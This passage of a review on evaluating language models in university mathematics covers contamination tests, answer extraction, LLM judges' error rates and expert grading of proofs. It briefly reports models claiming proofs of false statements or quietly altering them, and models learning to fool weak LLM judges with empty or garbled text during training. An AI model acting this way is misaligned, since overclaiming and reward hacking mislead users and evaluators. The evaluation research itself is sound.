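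The randomised versions are more useful when compared with each other. A model that had memorised one version would do better on it than on the others, but o1-mini scored almost the same on all three (68.02%, 67.95% and 68.04%). Those versions are now public, so a new model might have seen all of them, but the homework system can generate a fourth. If a model did much worse on the fourth than on the first three, that would be fairly clear evidence that exposure had raised its earlier scores, since slips would affect all four versions alike.

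### Altered Putnam problems

The Putnam competition, an annual contest for undergraduates in North America, is a good place to look for memorisation because its problems are famous and go back to 1938. Gulati, Miranda and colleagues (2025), in *Putnam-AXIOM*, collected 522 of them and wrote programs that produce altered versions of 100. One problem from 2011 is to count the points in a square grid, with coordinates from 0 to 2011, that can't be the end of a certain kind of spiral path. The answer is 10,053. The altered version uses different letters and wording, and its grid runs to 4,680, so the answer becomes 23,398. In both cases the answer is 5n − 2, where n is the largest coordinate, so the new problem is no harder than the old one.

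All 19 models scored lower on the altered problems, and for most of them the difference was too large to be due to chance. The strongest model, OpenAI's o1-preview from 2024, scored 41.9% on the full set. Its accuracy fell on the altered problems by 19.6 points according to the paper's abstract, but by 17% according to the results section. Gulati and colleagues attribute the drops to contamination.

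They also contaminated a model on purpose by training it on the original problems. Before this training, it solved 23% of the 100 originals and 12% of the altered versions. Afterwards, it solved 80% of the originals and 33% of the altered versions. The gap grew from 11 to 47 points, so altered problems can reveal heavy memorisation. But the score on the altered problems also nearly tripled, which means that a model can benefit from having seen the originals even when the problems are changed. This is not very surprising, because 63 of the 100 alterations change only the names and wording and leave the answer the same. A score on altered problems can therefore overstate what a model could do without having seen the originals.

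The opposite error is also possible, since an altered problem may be harder than the original. Hao, Zhai and Wan (2025) give the best evidence on this in *An Investigation of Robustness of LLMs in Mathematical Reasoning*. They took 1,051 Putnam problems and made five versions of each. Four versions only rename the variables, using descriptive words, unrelated words, misleading words or random letters. The fifth rewrites the problem so that the general plan of the proof still works but the setting and the answer change.

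A 1938 problem shows the difference between renaming a problem's variables and changing the problem itself. It asks for the ratio of height to radius that gives a buoy the largest volume for a fixed surface area. In the misleading version, the volume is called "surfacearea", but the mathematics is unchanged and the ratio is still 2√5/5. The rewritten version replaces the buoy's two cones with one, and the ratio becomes the solution of a cubic equation, about 1.552. The method is the same, but most students would find the second calculation messier.

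Across the 18 models in the main study, random letters lowered accuracy by about 3 points on average and rewriting lowered it by about 10. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the strongest of them, fell from 78.4% on the originals to 63.5% on the rewritten problems. To see how much of the drop came from the rewrites being harder, Hao and colleagues had another language model compare the difficulty of each original and its rewrite, without labeling which was which. It rated 487 of the rewrites as harder, 27 as easier and 537 as about the same. On those 537 pairs, the average drop was only 3.4 points.

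The drop is smaller for these pairs partly because the models also did worse on the original problems in this group, so their scores had less room to fall. In relative terms, rewriting the problems lowered the models' scores by about 35% on the full set and 16% on the pairs of similar difficulty. Roughly half of the effect, and perhaps more, therefore seems to come from difficulty. The rest could include differences in difficulty that the judging model did not detect.

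Giving variables descriptive names lowered average accuracy by less than a point, but the models failed 30% of the problems they had solved in the original wording. The average hardly moved because they also solved nearly as many problems that they had failed before. Each model had only one attempt at each version, so we'd expect roughly this result if many problems are close to the limit of what a model can do and a second attempt often turns out differently. A measure like effective accuracy would count all of those changes against the model.

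Researchers disagree about whether the models' training data included these problems. Gulati and colleagues think any model trained on internet text has probably been trained on Putnam questions. Hao and colleagues took most of the pre-2017 problems from scanned books, and argue that the usual collections of web text did not contain accurate machine-readable copies. They attribute the drop in scores on rewritten problems mainly to a failure to carry a plan over to a new setting. If they are right about the books, memorisation can't explain much of the drop.

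Newer models also show the effect. On a sample of 100 problems, DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 11.8 points lower with random letters and 23.7 points lower on rewritten problems, though it failed to return a usable solution to some of them. The smaller DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored between 19.5 and 26.4 points lower on rewritten problems in each of three runs, so a single unlucky run doesn't explain the drop. Harder problems could explain it, because these comparisons include rewrites of every difficulty.

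Scores don't drop in every test of this kind. *MathConstruct* (2025) covers competition problems in which the model must construct an object with given properties. When GPT-4o reworded the problems, nearly all the models scored about the same as before. The exception was o1-mini, whose score differed by 4.0 points, with a margin of error of 3.6. With 12 models, however, there is close to an even chance that at least one will show such a difference by luck, and the difference was no longer significant after a correction for this. The result suggests that the models weren't relying on memorised wording, but they may still have known the underlying problems.

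### Problems with and without solutions online

Gonzalez and colleagues checked QEDBENCH for contamination without altering its problems further. They had o3-deep-research, an OpenAI model that searches the web, look for a solution to each of the 272 reworded problems. It found solutions to 88 and none to 126. They left out the other 58, including all 19 in graph theory, because the search results were unclear. They then compared the marks human experts had given five models' proofs on the 88 problems with those on the 126.

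The average mark, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.826 for problems with solutions online and 0.809 for problems without. The difference of 0.017 is well within what chance would produce. DeepSeek-Prover-V2 had the largest difference of the five models, at 0.067, which was also not significant. For GPT-5 Pro, the difference was zero to three decimal places.

This is good evidence against a large advantage from solutions that are easy to find on the web. If models could recite the solutions that are online, they should have scored noticeably higher on the 88 problems. A smaller advantage is still possible. If all 1,070 marks were independent, the data would be compatible with a true difference of up to about 0.05. The marks are not fully independent, because the five models answered the same problems, and a problem that is hard for one is often hard for the others. Allowing for that could raise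 the limit to about 0.09.

The bigger difficulty is that a problem may be in the training data even if the search found no solution to it. A model may have learned from a digital copy of one of the textbooks behind the problems, or from a web page that the search missed or that has since disappeared. If the models had seen solutions to most problems in both groups, the two averages would be close together and the check would not detect this.

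The groups may also differ in difficulty. In combinatorics the models scored 0.19 higher on problems without online solutions, perhaps because those problems were easier. Some fields have very few problems to compare. Complex analysis, for example, has four with online solutions and two without. Abstract algebra allows one of the better comparisons, with 21 online and 20 offline, and the difference there was 0.009. Gonzalez and colleagues conclude that solving their problems reflects deduction rather than memorisation. Their check supports only the narrower conclusion that having a solution on the open web made little difference to the scores.

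### Comparing models with people

Human scores give some idea of how hard a benchmark is, but they need careful interpretation. On 100 UGMathBench problems, students averaged 56.5% on their first attempts and 96.1% on their last. The first-attempt average is fairer to compare with a model's single attempt, because the homework system marked the students' earlier answers before their last attempts, and the models had no such help. When Xu and colleagues prompted models to reconsider their previous answers, most improved only slightly, but a model that isn't told its answer is wrong has much less information than a student who is.

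The students also had the advantage of being familiar with the type of problem, because homework normally follows the lecture that teaches the method. Teachers would regard that familiarity as the purpose of the course. But a student's familiarity usually covers a few weeks of material, while a model's may cover every calculus book ever put online. The same benchmark score can therefore reflect quite different abilities to handle something new.

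Son and colleagues gave five teams of five people a harder test of 79 questions from SOOHAK and SOOHAK-Mini. The teams ranged from undergraduates with International Mathematical Olympiad medals to researchers with doctorates. They had about four and a half hours and could use computers and ordinary web searches but no AI. Together the teams solved 40 questions (50.6%), counting every question that at least one team got right. Gemini 3 Pro solved 48 (60.8%) with one attempt at each question.

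The combined figure favors the humans in one way, because it merges the best results of 25 people, but the time limit put them at a large disadvantage. Each team had less than three and a half minutes per question, and Son and colleagues noticed that people tended to avoid long questions full of notation even when these were not especially difficult, which models don't do. The teams would surely have solved more with a week instead of an afternoon.

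The ranking of the teams is more informative about construct validity. The best teams were mathematics undergraduates with olympiad experience, and the researchers scored lower. Son and colleagues attribute this to the format, which rewarded quick solutions across many fields, rather than to a lack of ability. That seems right, but it means the test, at least under this time limit, did not rank people by research ability. We should be equally careful about treating a model's score on it as a measure of research ability.

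### Proving false statements

Familiar problems nearly always have solutions, and a model can learn to respond as if every problem has one. Dekoninck and colleagues test for this with BrokenArXiv, a benchmark in which the model is given a false statement from research mathematics and told to try to prove it. One item defines the commuting probability of a finite group as the chance that two randomly chosen elements give the same product in either order. The model must then try to prove that some non-commutative group of odd order has a commuting probability of exactly 1/17, although no such group exists.

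At first Dekoninck and colleagues made the false statements by altering true ones from recent abstracts. Since August 2026 they have used claims that people had actually conjectured or predicted and that a new paper refutes. An LLM judge gives each response from 0 to 3 points:

- 0 points if the model claims to have proved the false statement.
- 1 point if it quietly changes the statement and proves something else.
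- 2 points if it admits that it changed the statement or could not prove it.
- 3 points if it points out that the statement is false.

The judge doesn't have to follow a difficult proof, because any claimed proof must be wrong. A model that always reported that it could not find a proof would score 66.7%.

Some models that are very good at finding answers score lower on BrokenArXiv than they would by always saying that they could not find a proof. On the September 2026 questions, Gemini 4 Argon got 87.7% on ArXivMath, ahead of Opus 5.5 with 82.1%, but it got 49.7% on BrokenArXiv, where Opus got 76.7%. No open model scores higher than it would by always saying that it could not find a proof. But in 168 responses to the August questions, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra never claimed to have proved a false statement. It identified the statement as false 77 times and said that it could not find a proof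 the other 91 times.

SOOHAK's 99 ill-posed problems also show that models that solve more problems aren't necessarily better at noticing flawed ones. Qwen3-235B averaged 56.2% on SOOHAK-Mini but only 2.7% on the ill-posed problems, which it nearly always answered anyway. GLM-5, another open model, was best at spotting the flaws, with 49.5%, but scored well below the leaders on the hard Challenge problems.

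Every statement in BrokenArXiv is false, so a model that called every statement false would get full marks without doing any mathematics. A developer could push a model in that direction by training it on similar questions. In the Qwen3.5-2B experiment, such practice raised the score on the true-or-false version by 10.6 points. Mixing in true statements and penalising models for calling them false would make the score harder to game.

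### When two benchmarks agree

The correlation of 0.95 between scores on ArXivMath and on FrontierMath's hardest tier, Tier 4, suggests that ArXivMath scores don't come mostly from quirks in how a language model words the questions. But a correlation ignores the overall level of scores, so it wouldn't change if contamination added ten points to every model's ArXivMath score. It would also stay high if the stronger models had practised more of the kind of question that both benchmarks use. The correlation is therefore little help in deciding how much of a score comes from ability and how much from familiarity.

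A high correlation also allows sizeable errors in predicting individual models' scores. If scores on one benchmark had a standard deviation of 25 points across the 28 models, predicting them from the other benchmark would typically be off by about 8 points, even with a correlation of 0.95. An error of that size could put two leading models in the wrong order.

Finally, a large new model usually beats a small old one at mathematics, programming and most other things, so almost any two difficult tests will rank them in the same order. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) therefore looks for two kinds of validity. Scores on mathematics tests should agree with one another (convergent validity) and agree less with scores on tests of other abilities (discriminant validity).

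Agreement between benchmark scores can be weak evidence on its own, as MathArena's results show. Across the five models in its main results table, August scores on ArXivMath and BrokenArXiv have a correlation of about 0.8. Five models are too few for a precise figure, but the correlation is high for two tests that reward such different behaviour, even though Gemini 4 Argon is excellent at one and poor at the other. A more convincing comparison would use models of similar overall strength and check whether those that do unusually well on one mathematics benchmark also do so on the other.

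## How is a final answer marked, and how often is the marking wrong?

To mark a final-answer problem, a program or language model has to find the answer in the response (extraction) and then decide whether it means the same as the reference answer (equivalence). Both steps are nearly trivial if the answer is an integer such as 71. But the answer to a university problem may also be an interval, a matrix, a list of critical points or a family of functions, and there are many correct ways to write each of these.

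### Finding the answer

Models are usually told to put the answer in a box so that a program can find it by searching for the LaTeX command that draws the box. If a model leaves out the command, the program may find nothing and give no credit, even when the last sentence clearly states the answer.

Hugging Face's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025) describes a failure of this kind that affected thousands of scores. Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly available models, ranked them on its Open LLM Leaderboard, where the mathematics task was the 1,324 hardest problems in MATH. The marking program looked for an exact closing sentence taken from the 2022 Minerva paper. Every prompt included five examples of the format, but many models finished in their own words or put the answer in a box instead, and the program then extracted no answer.

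In *Re-evaluate Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct*, a discussion thread on the company's site, ChuckMcSneed asked why that model scored so much lower on MATH than its base model. The leaderboard's staff replied that it had not used the required sentence, and that the leaderboard did not count correct answers in any other format. The leaderboard presented the result as a mathematics score, so a reader would not have guessed that a model could lose most of its marks for not using the required closing sentence. The rule is defensible if the aim is to test mathematics and format-following together.

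After a marking program finds the text of the answer, it has to convert that text into a mathematical object. Hugging Face's old program reduced the equation 2x + 4y + z − 19 = 0 to the number 0, and it could not read matrices, unions of intervals or "100%". *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025), which compares several marking programs, warns that parsing the reference answer directly can alter it too, in which case the program marks every response against the wrong expression.

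An LLM judge avoids much of this because it can read the whole response, but its verdict must then be extracted from its own output. In U-MATH, a second language model reduces that output to "yes", "no" or "inconclusive". When Chernyshev and colleagues tried Llama-3.1 8B as a judge, 22.9% of its judgments were inconclusive, while o3-mini, the judge they chose for U-MATH, had none.

### Deciding whether two answers are equal

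The simplest test of equivalence is string matching, the character-by-character comparison that MATH used in 2021. It rejects a correct answer whenever a harmless difference remains after both answers are converted to a standard form. *TinyV* (2025), a study of correct answers that rule-based programs reject, includes "f(x) = 2 x" and "f(x)=2x", which differ only in spacing, and the same union of intervals ending once in +∞ and once in ∞.

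A symbolic checker typically subtracts one expression from the other and tests whether the difference simplifies to zero. It has trouble when the response and the reference answer are of different types, such as the equation "k = 1" and the number 1, or the decimal 0.333333 and the fraction 1/3. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of 3 hours and 180 minutes, which a program can match only if it converts units. Programmers can write rules only for the cases they think of, and some rules are debatable. Hugging Face's new checker accepts 0.333333 for 1/3, which is sensible for a measurement but questionable when a problem asks for an exact value.

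Sometimes two right answers are not equal at all. One U-MATH problem asks for the indefinite integral of 20 cos³(−10x) / (21 sin⁷(−10x)). Leaving out the arbitrary constant, the reference answer is

cot⁶(10x)/63 + cot⁴(10x)/42,

and a model's answer simplifies to

csc⁶(10x)/63 − csc⁴(10x)/42.

If we use cot² = csc² − 1 to expand the first expression in powers of csc² and then subtract the second, only 1/126 remains. Both answers are correct, because an indefinite integral is only determined up to a constant, but a checker that requires a difference of zero will reject the model's answer. The checker should instead differentiate both expressions and compare the results. This comparison must be limited to problems that ask for an indefinite integral, because an extra 1/126 in the answer to a definite integral is a mistake.

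An LLM judge that sees the problem can take this into account, but how much it accepts depends on its instructions. U-MATH's judge may do any algebra it needs. *Eliciting Reasoning in Language Models with Cognitive Tools* (2025) used GPT-4.1 to mark answers to MATH problems, and allowed only "trivial simplifications" and numerical answers within a reasonable tolerance. That judge receives the two answers without the problem. It should accept (x + 1)² for x² + 2x + 1, but would probably reject the integral above, both because the algebra is not trivial and because the judge isn't told that a constant doesn't matter. Two papers that both report using "an LLM judge" may therefore have applied different standards.

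### What a new checker did to published scores

In February 2025, Hugging Face replaced its old marking program with a more flexible one called Math-Verify and re-evaluated all 3,751 models submitted to the leaderboard. On average, each model gained 4.66 points, or about 61 more problems marked correct.

The gains were very uneven, so the ranking changed, which showed that the old one had partly reflected how models presented their final answers. Qwen models' scores more than doubled, and DeepSeek models' scores almost tripled because these models usually put their answers in boxes, which the old program couldn't read. The biggest average gains were in algebra (8.27 points) and prealgebra (6.93), where answers are often sets or matrices, and a few models gained nearly 90 points in those subjects. Nvidia's AceMath models moved to the top of the mathematics ranking. On the overall leaderboard,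 which covers other tasks too, the first four places stayed the same, but some models rose by 200 places or more.

Hugging Face's claim that Math-Verify completely fixes the problems the company lists is a little optimistic. *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* notes that Math-Verify can still go wrong on unusual formatting and on problems with several answers. Hugging Face's own table of repaired cases shows Math-Verify reading a boxed 41 as 4, though this may be a typing error.

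Huang and colleagues measured how often such checkers are wrong. They collected 8,000 responses to problems from four mathematical training sets and used GPT-4o to label each answer as right or wrong. They compared 1,000 of these labels with human ones and found very close agreement (a kappa of 0.93, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance). They then tested three symbolic checkers, including Math-Verify, on the responses of a strong reasoning model.

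The checkers' mistakes were nearly all false rejections. More than 99% of the answers they accepted were right, but they accepted only 86% of the right answers on average, and as few as 78% on one of the harder sets.

Acceptance also fell as the models got stronger. Huang and colleagues attribute this to strong models solving harder problems, which tend to have more complicated answers. If that is right, a symbolic checker lowers the best models' scores the most and makes progress look slower than it is.

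A common compromise is to run the symbolic checker first and pass only the answers it rejects to an LLM judge. In Huang and colleagues' tests, this hybrid accepted about 3 percentage points more of the correct answers than the checker alone, and over 98% of the answers it accepted were still correct. However, small LLM judges that wrote out their reasoning before giving a verdict were easy to fool with empty characters or garbled text, and some models learned to exploit such flaws when trained with the judge's verdicts as rewards. The risk is greater in training than in testing, because a model taking a benchmark normally gets no feedback from the judge, but it would still be unwise to use the same judge for both.

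### µ-MATH, a test for judges

Chernyshev and colleagues built a second benchmark, µ-MATH, to test how well LLM judges mark solutions to university mathematics problems. It uses 271 text-only problems from U-MATH. Four models (GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Llama-3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 72B) each wrote one solution to each problem, for a total of 1,084 solutions.

To label each solution reliably, the team first ran the answers through Gradarius's software, which tests whether two expressions are formally equivalent. If the software found a match, they labelled the solution as right. If it didn't, the answer might be wrong or the software might have failed to read it, so mathematicians labelled these solutions, about 40% of the total, by hand.

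The main measure of a judge is the F1 score. For the verdict "correct", it combines the proportion of solutions marked correct that are actually correct with the proportion of correct solutions that the judge marks correct. Chernyshev and colleagues calculate the same score for "incorrect" and average the two.

OpenAI's o1 was the best judge in early 2025, with an F1 score of 90.1%, followed by o3-mini with 89.6%. Each gave the wrong verdict on roughly one solution in ten. No model without long reasoning scored above 81.5%.

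Two judges with nearly the same F1 score can make very different errors. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had an F1 score of 74.8% and Qwen2.5-Math 72B had 74.0%, but Claude accepted 62.5% of the right solutions and rejected 89.5% of the wrong ones, while Qwen accepted 80.9% and rejected 66.8%.

In one example, the problem asks for the derivative of a complicated square root. The reference answer is the square root times a single large fraction, and the model's answer is the same square root times half the sum of three small fractions. Claude noted that the two looked different and rejected the answer as not equivalent. Qwen put the three fractions over a common denominator, got the large fraction and accepted the answer. Chernyshev and colleagues find that lenient judges like Qwen are more likely to work through the long algebra needed to recognise a correct answer written in a different form, but also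 more likely to reason their way to accepting a wrong one.

A model that solves problems well doesn't always mark them well. Qwen2.5-Math solved 68.7% of U-MATH's text problems and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 40.7%, yet Claude was a slightly better judge. More detailed instructions can also improve marking, at least for weaker judges. Gemini 1.5 Pro's judging score rose from 69.8% to 81.5% when the prompt spelled out the steps to follow, but the same change made almost no difference to o1 and o3-mini.

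### How marking errors change a score

Let p be a model's true accuracy, a the share of right answers that the judge accepts, and b the share of wrong answers that it rejects. The right answers make up a fraction p of the total, and the judge accepts a of them. The wrong answers make up 1 − p, and the judge mistakenly accepts 1 − b of those. The accuracy that the benchmark reports is therefore

observed accuracy = a × p + (1 − b) × (1 − p).

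On µ-MATH, o3-mini had a = 0.890 and b = 0.902. A benchmark marked with those error rates would report the following scores.

| True accuracy | Observed accuracy |
|---|---|
| 20% | 25.6% |
| 47% | 47.0% |
| 70% | 65.2% |
| 90% | 81.1% |
| 93% | 83.5% |
| 100% | 89.0% |

The judge's errors raise the scores of weak models, which give many wrong answers for it to accept by mistake, and lower the scores of strong models. The errors also shrink the gaps between models. Each point of true accuracy adds only a + b − 1 = 0.792 of a point to the observed score, so a true lead of 3 points (93% against 90%) appears as 2.4. Adding problems to the benchmark would not fix this, because it isn't caused by chance.

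If we know a and b, we can reverse the calculation:

true accuracy = (observed accuracy − (1 − b)) / (a + b − 1).

The formula converts an observed score of 83.5% to 93%. It works only if a + b is greater than 1, meaning the judge is more likely to accept a right answer than a wrong one.

A judge's F1 score is a poor guide to its effect on results. The F1 scores of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Qwen2.5-Math 72B differ by less than a point. By the same arithmetic, however, a model with a true accuracy of 70% would score 47% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet's error rates on µ-MATH and 67% with Qwen2.5-Math 72B's.

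o3-mini marked the answers behind U-MATH's published scores, but its rates on µ-MATH can't be used to correct those scores. Chernyshev and colleagues deliberately chose problems for µ-MATH that are hard to mark, so the rates are wrong for U-MATH as a whole. For example, o1 scored 93.1% on the text problems, which would be impossible if o3-mini accepted only 89% of right answers, and the formula turns that score into a true accuracy of 105%.

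We can roughly estimate the real figure by assuming that o3-mini had its µ-MATH error rates on those 271 problems and marked the other 629 text problems perfectly. It would then have rejected about 3.3% of right answers overall, and o1's true accuracy would be about 96%. Of the roughly 62 problems that o1 officially failed, o3-mini would have wrongly rejected about 29. This is a guess, since o3-mini surely made some mistakes on the other 629 problems, and its error rates on o1's solutions may differ from those on the four older models. But it suggests that, even with a good judge, marking errors could account for a large share of a leading model's recorded failures.

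### When the errors favour one model

So far a and b have been the same for every model. If they differ from model to model, the marking can change the order of the models as well as the gaps between their scores.

For the same two models, with true accuracies of 93% and 90%, the judge might accept 89% of the first model's right answers but 93% of the second's, perhaps because the second writes its answers in a more conventional form. The first would still score 83.5%, but the second would now score 84.7% and take the lead. Any acceptance rate above about 91.6% for the second model would reverse the order.

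This also happens with real judges. Toloka, where several of U-MATH's builders work, publishes the *U-MATH / μ-MATH leaderboard*, which lists each judge's error rates separately for each model's solutions. From these percentages we can calculate how many of each model's 271 solutions each judge accepted.

| | GPT-4o's solutions | Qwen2.5 72B's solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Actually right | 140 (51.7%) | 155 (57.2%) |
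| Score from GPT-4o as judge | 123 (45.4%) | 123 (45.4%) |
| Score from Qwen2.5-Math 7B as judge | 182 (67.2%) | 170 (62.7%) |

Qwen2.5 72B solved 15 more problems than GPT-4o. The two models tie when GPT-4o judges the answers, and GPT-4o leads by 12 when Qwen2.5-Math 7B, a much weaker judge, does.

Chernyshev and colleagues saw no noticeable tendency for judges to favour their own solutions. GPT-4o accepted 72% of its own right answers and 67% of Qwen's, but with about 150 answers on each side, that difference could easily be chance. Qwen2.5-Math 7B accepted a smaller share of its own relative's right answers than of GPT-4o's. The researchers did find that judges consistently marked Llama's solutions more accurately than average and Qwen's less accurately. With GPT-4o as judge, most of the extra accuracy on Llama's solutions comes from the wrong ones, of which it caught 91%, compared with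 83% or 84% for the other three models. Llama-3.1 8B was by far the weakest of the four, so its mistakes were probably easier to spot.

### Two judges on the same olympiad answers

*Benchmarks Saturate When the Model Gets Smarter Than the Judge* (Ballon, Algaba and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that the choice of judge can change a ranking of strong models. Ballon and colleagues first cleaned up Omni-MATH, a large set of olympiad problems, to produce Omni-MATH-2. They then gave 4,181 problems with exact answers to five models from late 2025 and marked every response twice, once with Omni-Judge, an inexpensive open model that the makers of Omni-MATH had trained for the purpose, and once with GPT-5 mini.

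| Model | Score from Omni-Judge | Score from GPT-5 mini | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 83.4% | 89.9% | +6.5 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 87.0% | 86.9% | −0.1 |
| GPT-5 | 83.5% | 84.5% | +1.1 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 77.5% | 83.0% | +5.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 74.9% | 79.3% | +4.4 |

The problems and responses are the same in both columns, but Kimi leads by more than 3 points when Omni-Judge marks the answers, and Gemini leads by 3 points when GPT-5 mini does. GPT-5 mini doesn't seem to have been biased towards the larger GPT-5, which gained much less from the change of judge than Gemini, DeepSeek or Claude did.

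To find out which judge was right, two mathematicians examined 100 of the 338 cases in which the judges disagreed about an answer by GPT-5. In 14 of these, the problem or its reference answer was at fault. After setting those aside, they counted 81 mistakes by Omni-Judge, the older judge, and 3 by GPT-5 mini, so Omni-Judge was wrong in 96.4% of the disagreements. That figure applies only to disagreements, and the judges agreed on about 92% of GPT-5's answers. GPT-5 mini's overall error rate is unknown because nobody checked the answers on which the judges agreed, where both might have made the same mistake.

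The usual reason was a failure to recognise equivalent answers. In one case Omni-Judge rejected (3 + √93)/6 because the reference answer was 1/2 + √93/6. Other cases were much harder. A problem about permutations has the reference answer

min(n, 1) + min(n − 1, 3) + min(n − 2, 5) + … + min(1, 2n − 1),

and GPT-5 gave n(n + 1)/3, rounded up to a whole number. They are equal for every n, but the mathematicians needed a proof to be sure, and they worked it out with the help of several language models. Marking an answer like this is a mathematics problem in its own right.

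Marking errors can also nearly cancel out in a model's total score. The judges disagreed on 338 of GPT-5's answers, but its two scores differ by only about 44 answers, so Omni-Judge must have rejected about 190 answers that GPT-5 mini accepted, and accepted about 150 that GPT-5 mini rejected. Someone who saw only the totals would have thought that the judges agreed well.

For most models, the gap between the judges widened on harder problems. Gemini's score was 3.3 points lower with Omni-Judge on the easiest quarter of the problems and 12.0 points lower on the hardest quarter. Kimi's was 1.5 points lower on the easiest quarter and 3.9 points higher on the hardest. The largest disagreements were in calculus (including precalculus), the part of Omni-MATH closest to a university course, although it has only 203 problems.

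Ballon and colleagues conclude that a judge should be clearly more capable than the models it marks, or that several judges should look at disputed answers. Using several judges is more practical when the model under test is the best available. Requiring a clearly more capable judge is probably stricter than necessary, because a judge with a reference answer only has to compare two expressions. GPT-5 mini did that well on answers from models that were better at mathematics than it was. The permutation problem is an exception, but such cases are a small part of most benchmarks.

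### When marking is no longer the main problem

MathArena's recent experience suggests that marking errors on some benchmarks have become too rare to matter much. Until August 2026, Dekoninck and colleagues marked final answers with a symbolic checker. If the checker couldn't read an answer, they had the model restate it in the right format. An LLM judge also marked every answer, and a person reviewed the less than 1% of answers on which the judge and the checker disagreed.

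As the problems got harder, the checker broke more often and needed more manual repairs, so the team replaced it with an LLM judge. *Rethinking Math Reasoning Evaluation* (Yosef, Anschel and colleagues, 2026) had proposed the same kind of change in April. Dekoninck and colleagues then ran the new judge on all earlier editions of ArXivMath, and it agreed with the correct label on 99.65% of responses. It was wrong on about one response in 286, compared with one in ten for the best judges on µ-MATH.

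Newer judges are only part of the reason for this difference. ArXivMath uses questions with a single exact answer, whereas U-MATH includes antiderivatives and multi-part answers, and µ-MATH contains the ones that are hardest to mark. Rerunning µ-MATH with a judge from late 2026 would show how much of the difference comes from better models. The 99.65% also has limits, because the correct labels came from the old system, so a mistake that the old checker and the old judge both made would have gone unnoticed. The earlier editions also contain easier questions than the ones the judge has marked since August, though harder questions don't necessarily have answers that are harder to compare.

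Marking errors would hardly affect a ranking on ArXivMath even if the true error rate were twice as high. The August edition has 57 questions, each worth 1.75 points, and at an error rate of 0.35% we would expect one marking error in about five runs through the edition. Luck with one or two questions affects a ranking far more. Faulty problems probably do too, since an estimated 2.7% of UGMathBench problems are faulty.

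Marking is no longer the main source of error for new benchmarks with short, exact answers and a strong judge. It can still be the main source of error in older scores from a string matcher, a strict symbolic checker or a weak judge. These scores may be several points too low and shouldn't be compared with newer ones until the old responses are marked again. The same can be true of scores on problems with long or many-part answers, where the model gets no credit for a problem if the marker fails to recognise one equivalent expression.

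The third is a score close to 100%. Marking errors then have to be rare even compared with the few answers that are really wrong. If a model's true accuracy is 99% and the judge wrongly rejects 0.35% of its right answers, about a quarter of its apparent failures are marking errors. At the 3.3% guessed above for o3-mini on U-MATH, the share would be more than three quarters. These cases are also the easiest to check by hand, because false rejections can only be among the answers that the judge marked wrong. A model that scores 93% on 900 problems has only about 60 of those.

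## How are written proofs graded, and can the grades be trusted?

A good LLM judge now makes very few mistakes when comparing a short answer with a reference answer. But that comparison doesn't check the argument, and much of university mathematics consists of arguments. To score a proof, a grader has to decide whether each step follows. Benchmark builders use human experts or LLM judges for this, or ask models for formal proofs that a computer can check.

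### Right answers with wrong arguments

One task in AdvancedMathBench, the proof benchmark by Kong and colleagues, is to set up a minimisation problem and use it to show that the circle has the shortest perimeter of all smooth closed curves enclosing a fixed area. One model showed that a shortest curve would have to bend equally at every point, which makes it a circle, and concluded that the circle is the shortest curve.

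The conclusion is true, and the model would have received full credit on a final-answer question asking which curve is shortest. The expert who reviewed the proof found a fatal error in the last step, because the model never showed that a shortest curve exists. The same reasoning would prove that 1 is the largest positive whole number, since every other positive whole number is smaller than its square and so can't be the largest. That argument assumes, without proof, that a largest number exists.

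*Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) notes that leading models often fail to give a valid argument even when their final answer is correct. Many theorems also have no final answer to check. For example, a task to prove that every connected planar graph has a dual already states the conclusion.

### Grading by experts

QEDBench, the set of 272 late undergraduate and early graduate problems by Gonzalez and colleagues, has the most detailed published grading of university-level proofs. Its ten subjects are analysis, complex analysis, abstract algebra, discrete mathematics, probability, ordinary differential equations, number theory, combinatorics, algorithms and graph theory. Five models from 2025 wrote a proof for each problem, and 48 experts with doctoral-level training graded them on this scale:

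| Mark | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | Complete and correct |
| 0.9 | One small oversight, such as a true fact left unexplained |
| 0.75 | One small error that does not affect the rest |
| 0.5 | Several small errors, or one that carries over into later steps |
| 0.25 | Many errors, or a large early one that ruins the rest |
| 0 | No proof, a proof of something else, or one built on invented facts |

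A proof passes if it gets at least 0.9. The pass mark therefore separates proofs that leave something unexplained from proofs that get something wrong. Where possible, two experts graded each problem independently, and a third settled disagreements. Grading took about 45 minutes per proof, so few groups can do this for every new model.

The experts passed 67.7% of the proofs. Gemini 3.0 Pro had the highest pass rate, 86.4%, followed by GPT-5 Pro with 76.8%. Pass rates varied widely by subject. Gemini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both passed on every differential equations problem, but of the 19 graph theory problems, Gemini passed on 17 and Claude on only 3. In combinatorics, the pass rates were 72.7% for Gemini, 27.3% for Claude and 9.1% for DeepSeek-Prover-V2.

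Gonzalez and colleagues attribute this to the difference between subjects where a standard method often works and subjects where the solver has to construct something new, such as a one-to-one matching between two sets. Their explanation fits Claude's results well, but Gemini scored 89.5% in graph theory, so the difficulty isn't common to all language models.

Experts can catch errors that are hard to find by checking a proof line by line. One expert gave all five models 0.5 for their proofs that a connected planar graph has a dual, a second graph with one vertex for each face of the first. The expert noticed that none of the proofs used the assumption that the graph is connected. The result fails without that assumption, so any proof that doesn't use it has a gap. Grok 4, one of the LLM judges, gave Gemini's proof 0.9.

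An expert's mark can also depend on what the expert thinks the exercise is for. In one number theory problem, the task is to prove that the ratio of the nth prime to n log n can't stay above 1 by a fixed margin forever, or below 1 by a fixed margin forever. The prime number theorem implies that the ratio approaches 1, so both claims follow immediately. The expert gave Claude Sonnet 4.5's proof 0.5 because it assumed the theorem, which the expert thought made the question pointless. GPT-5.2 Pro, acting as a judge, gave the same proof 0.9.

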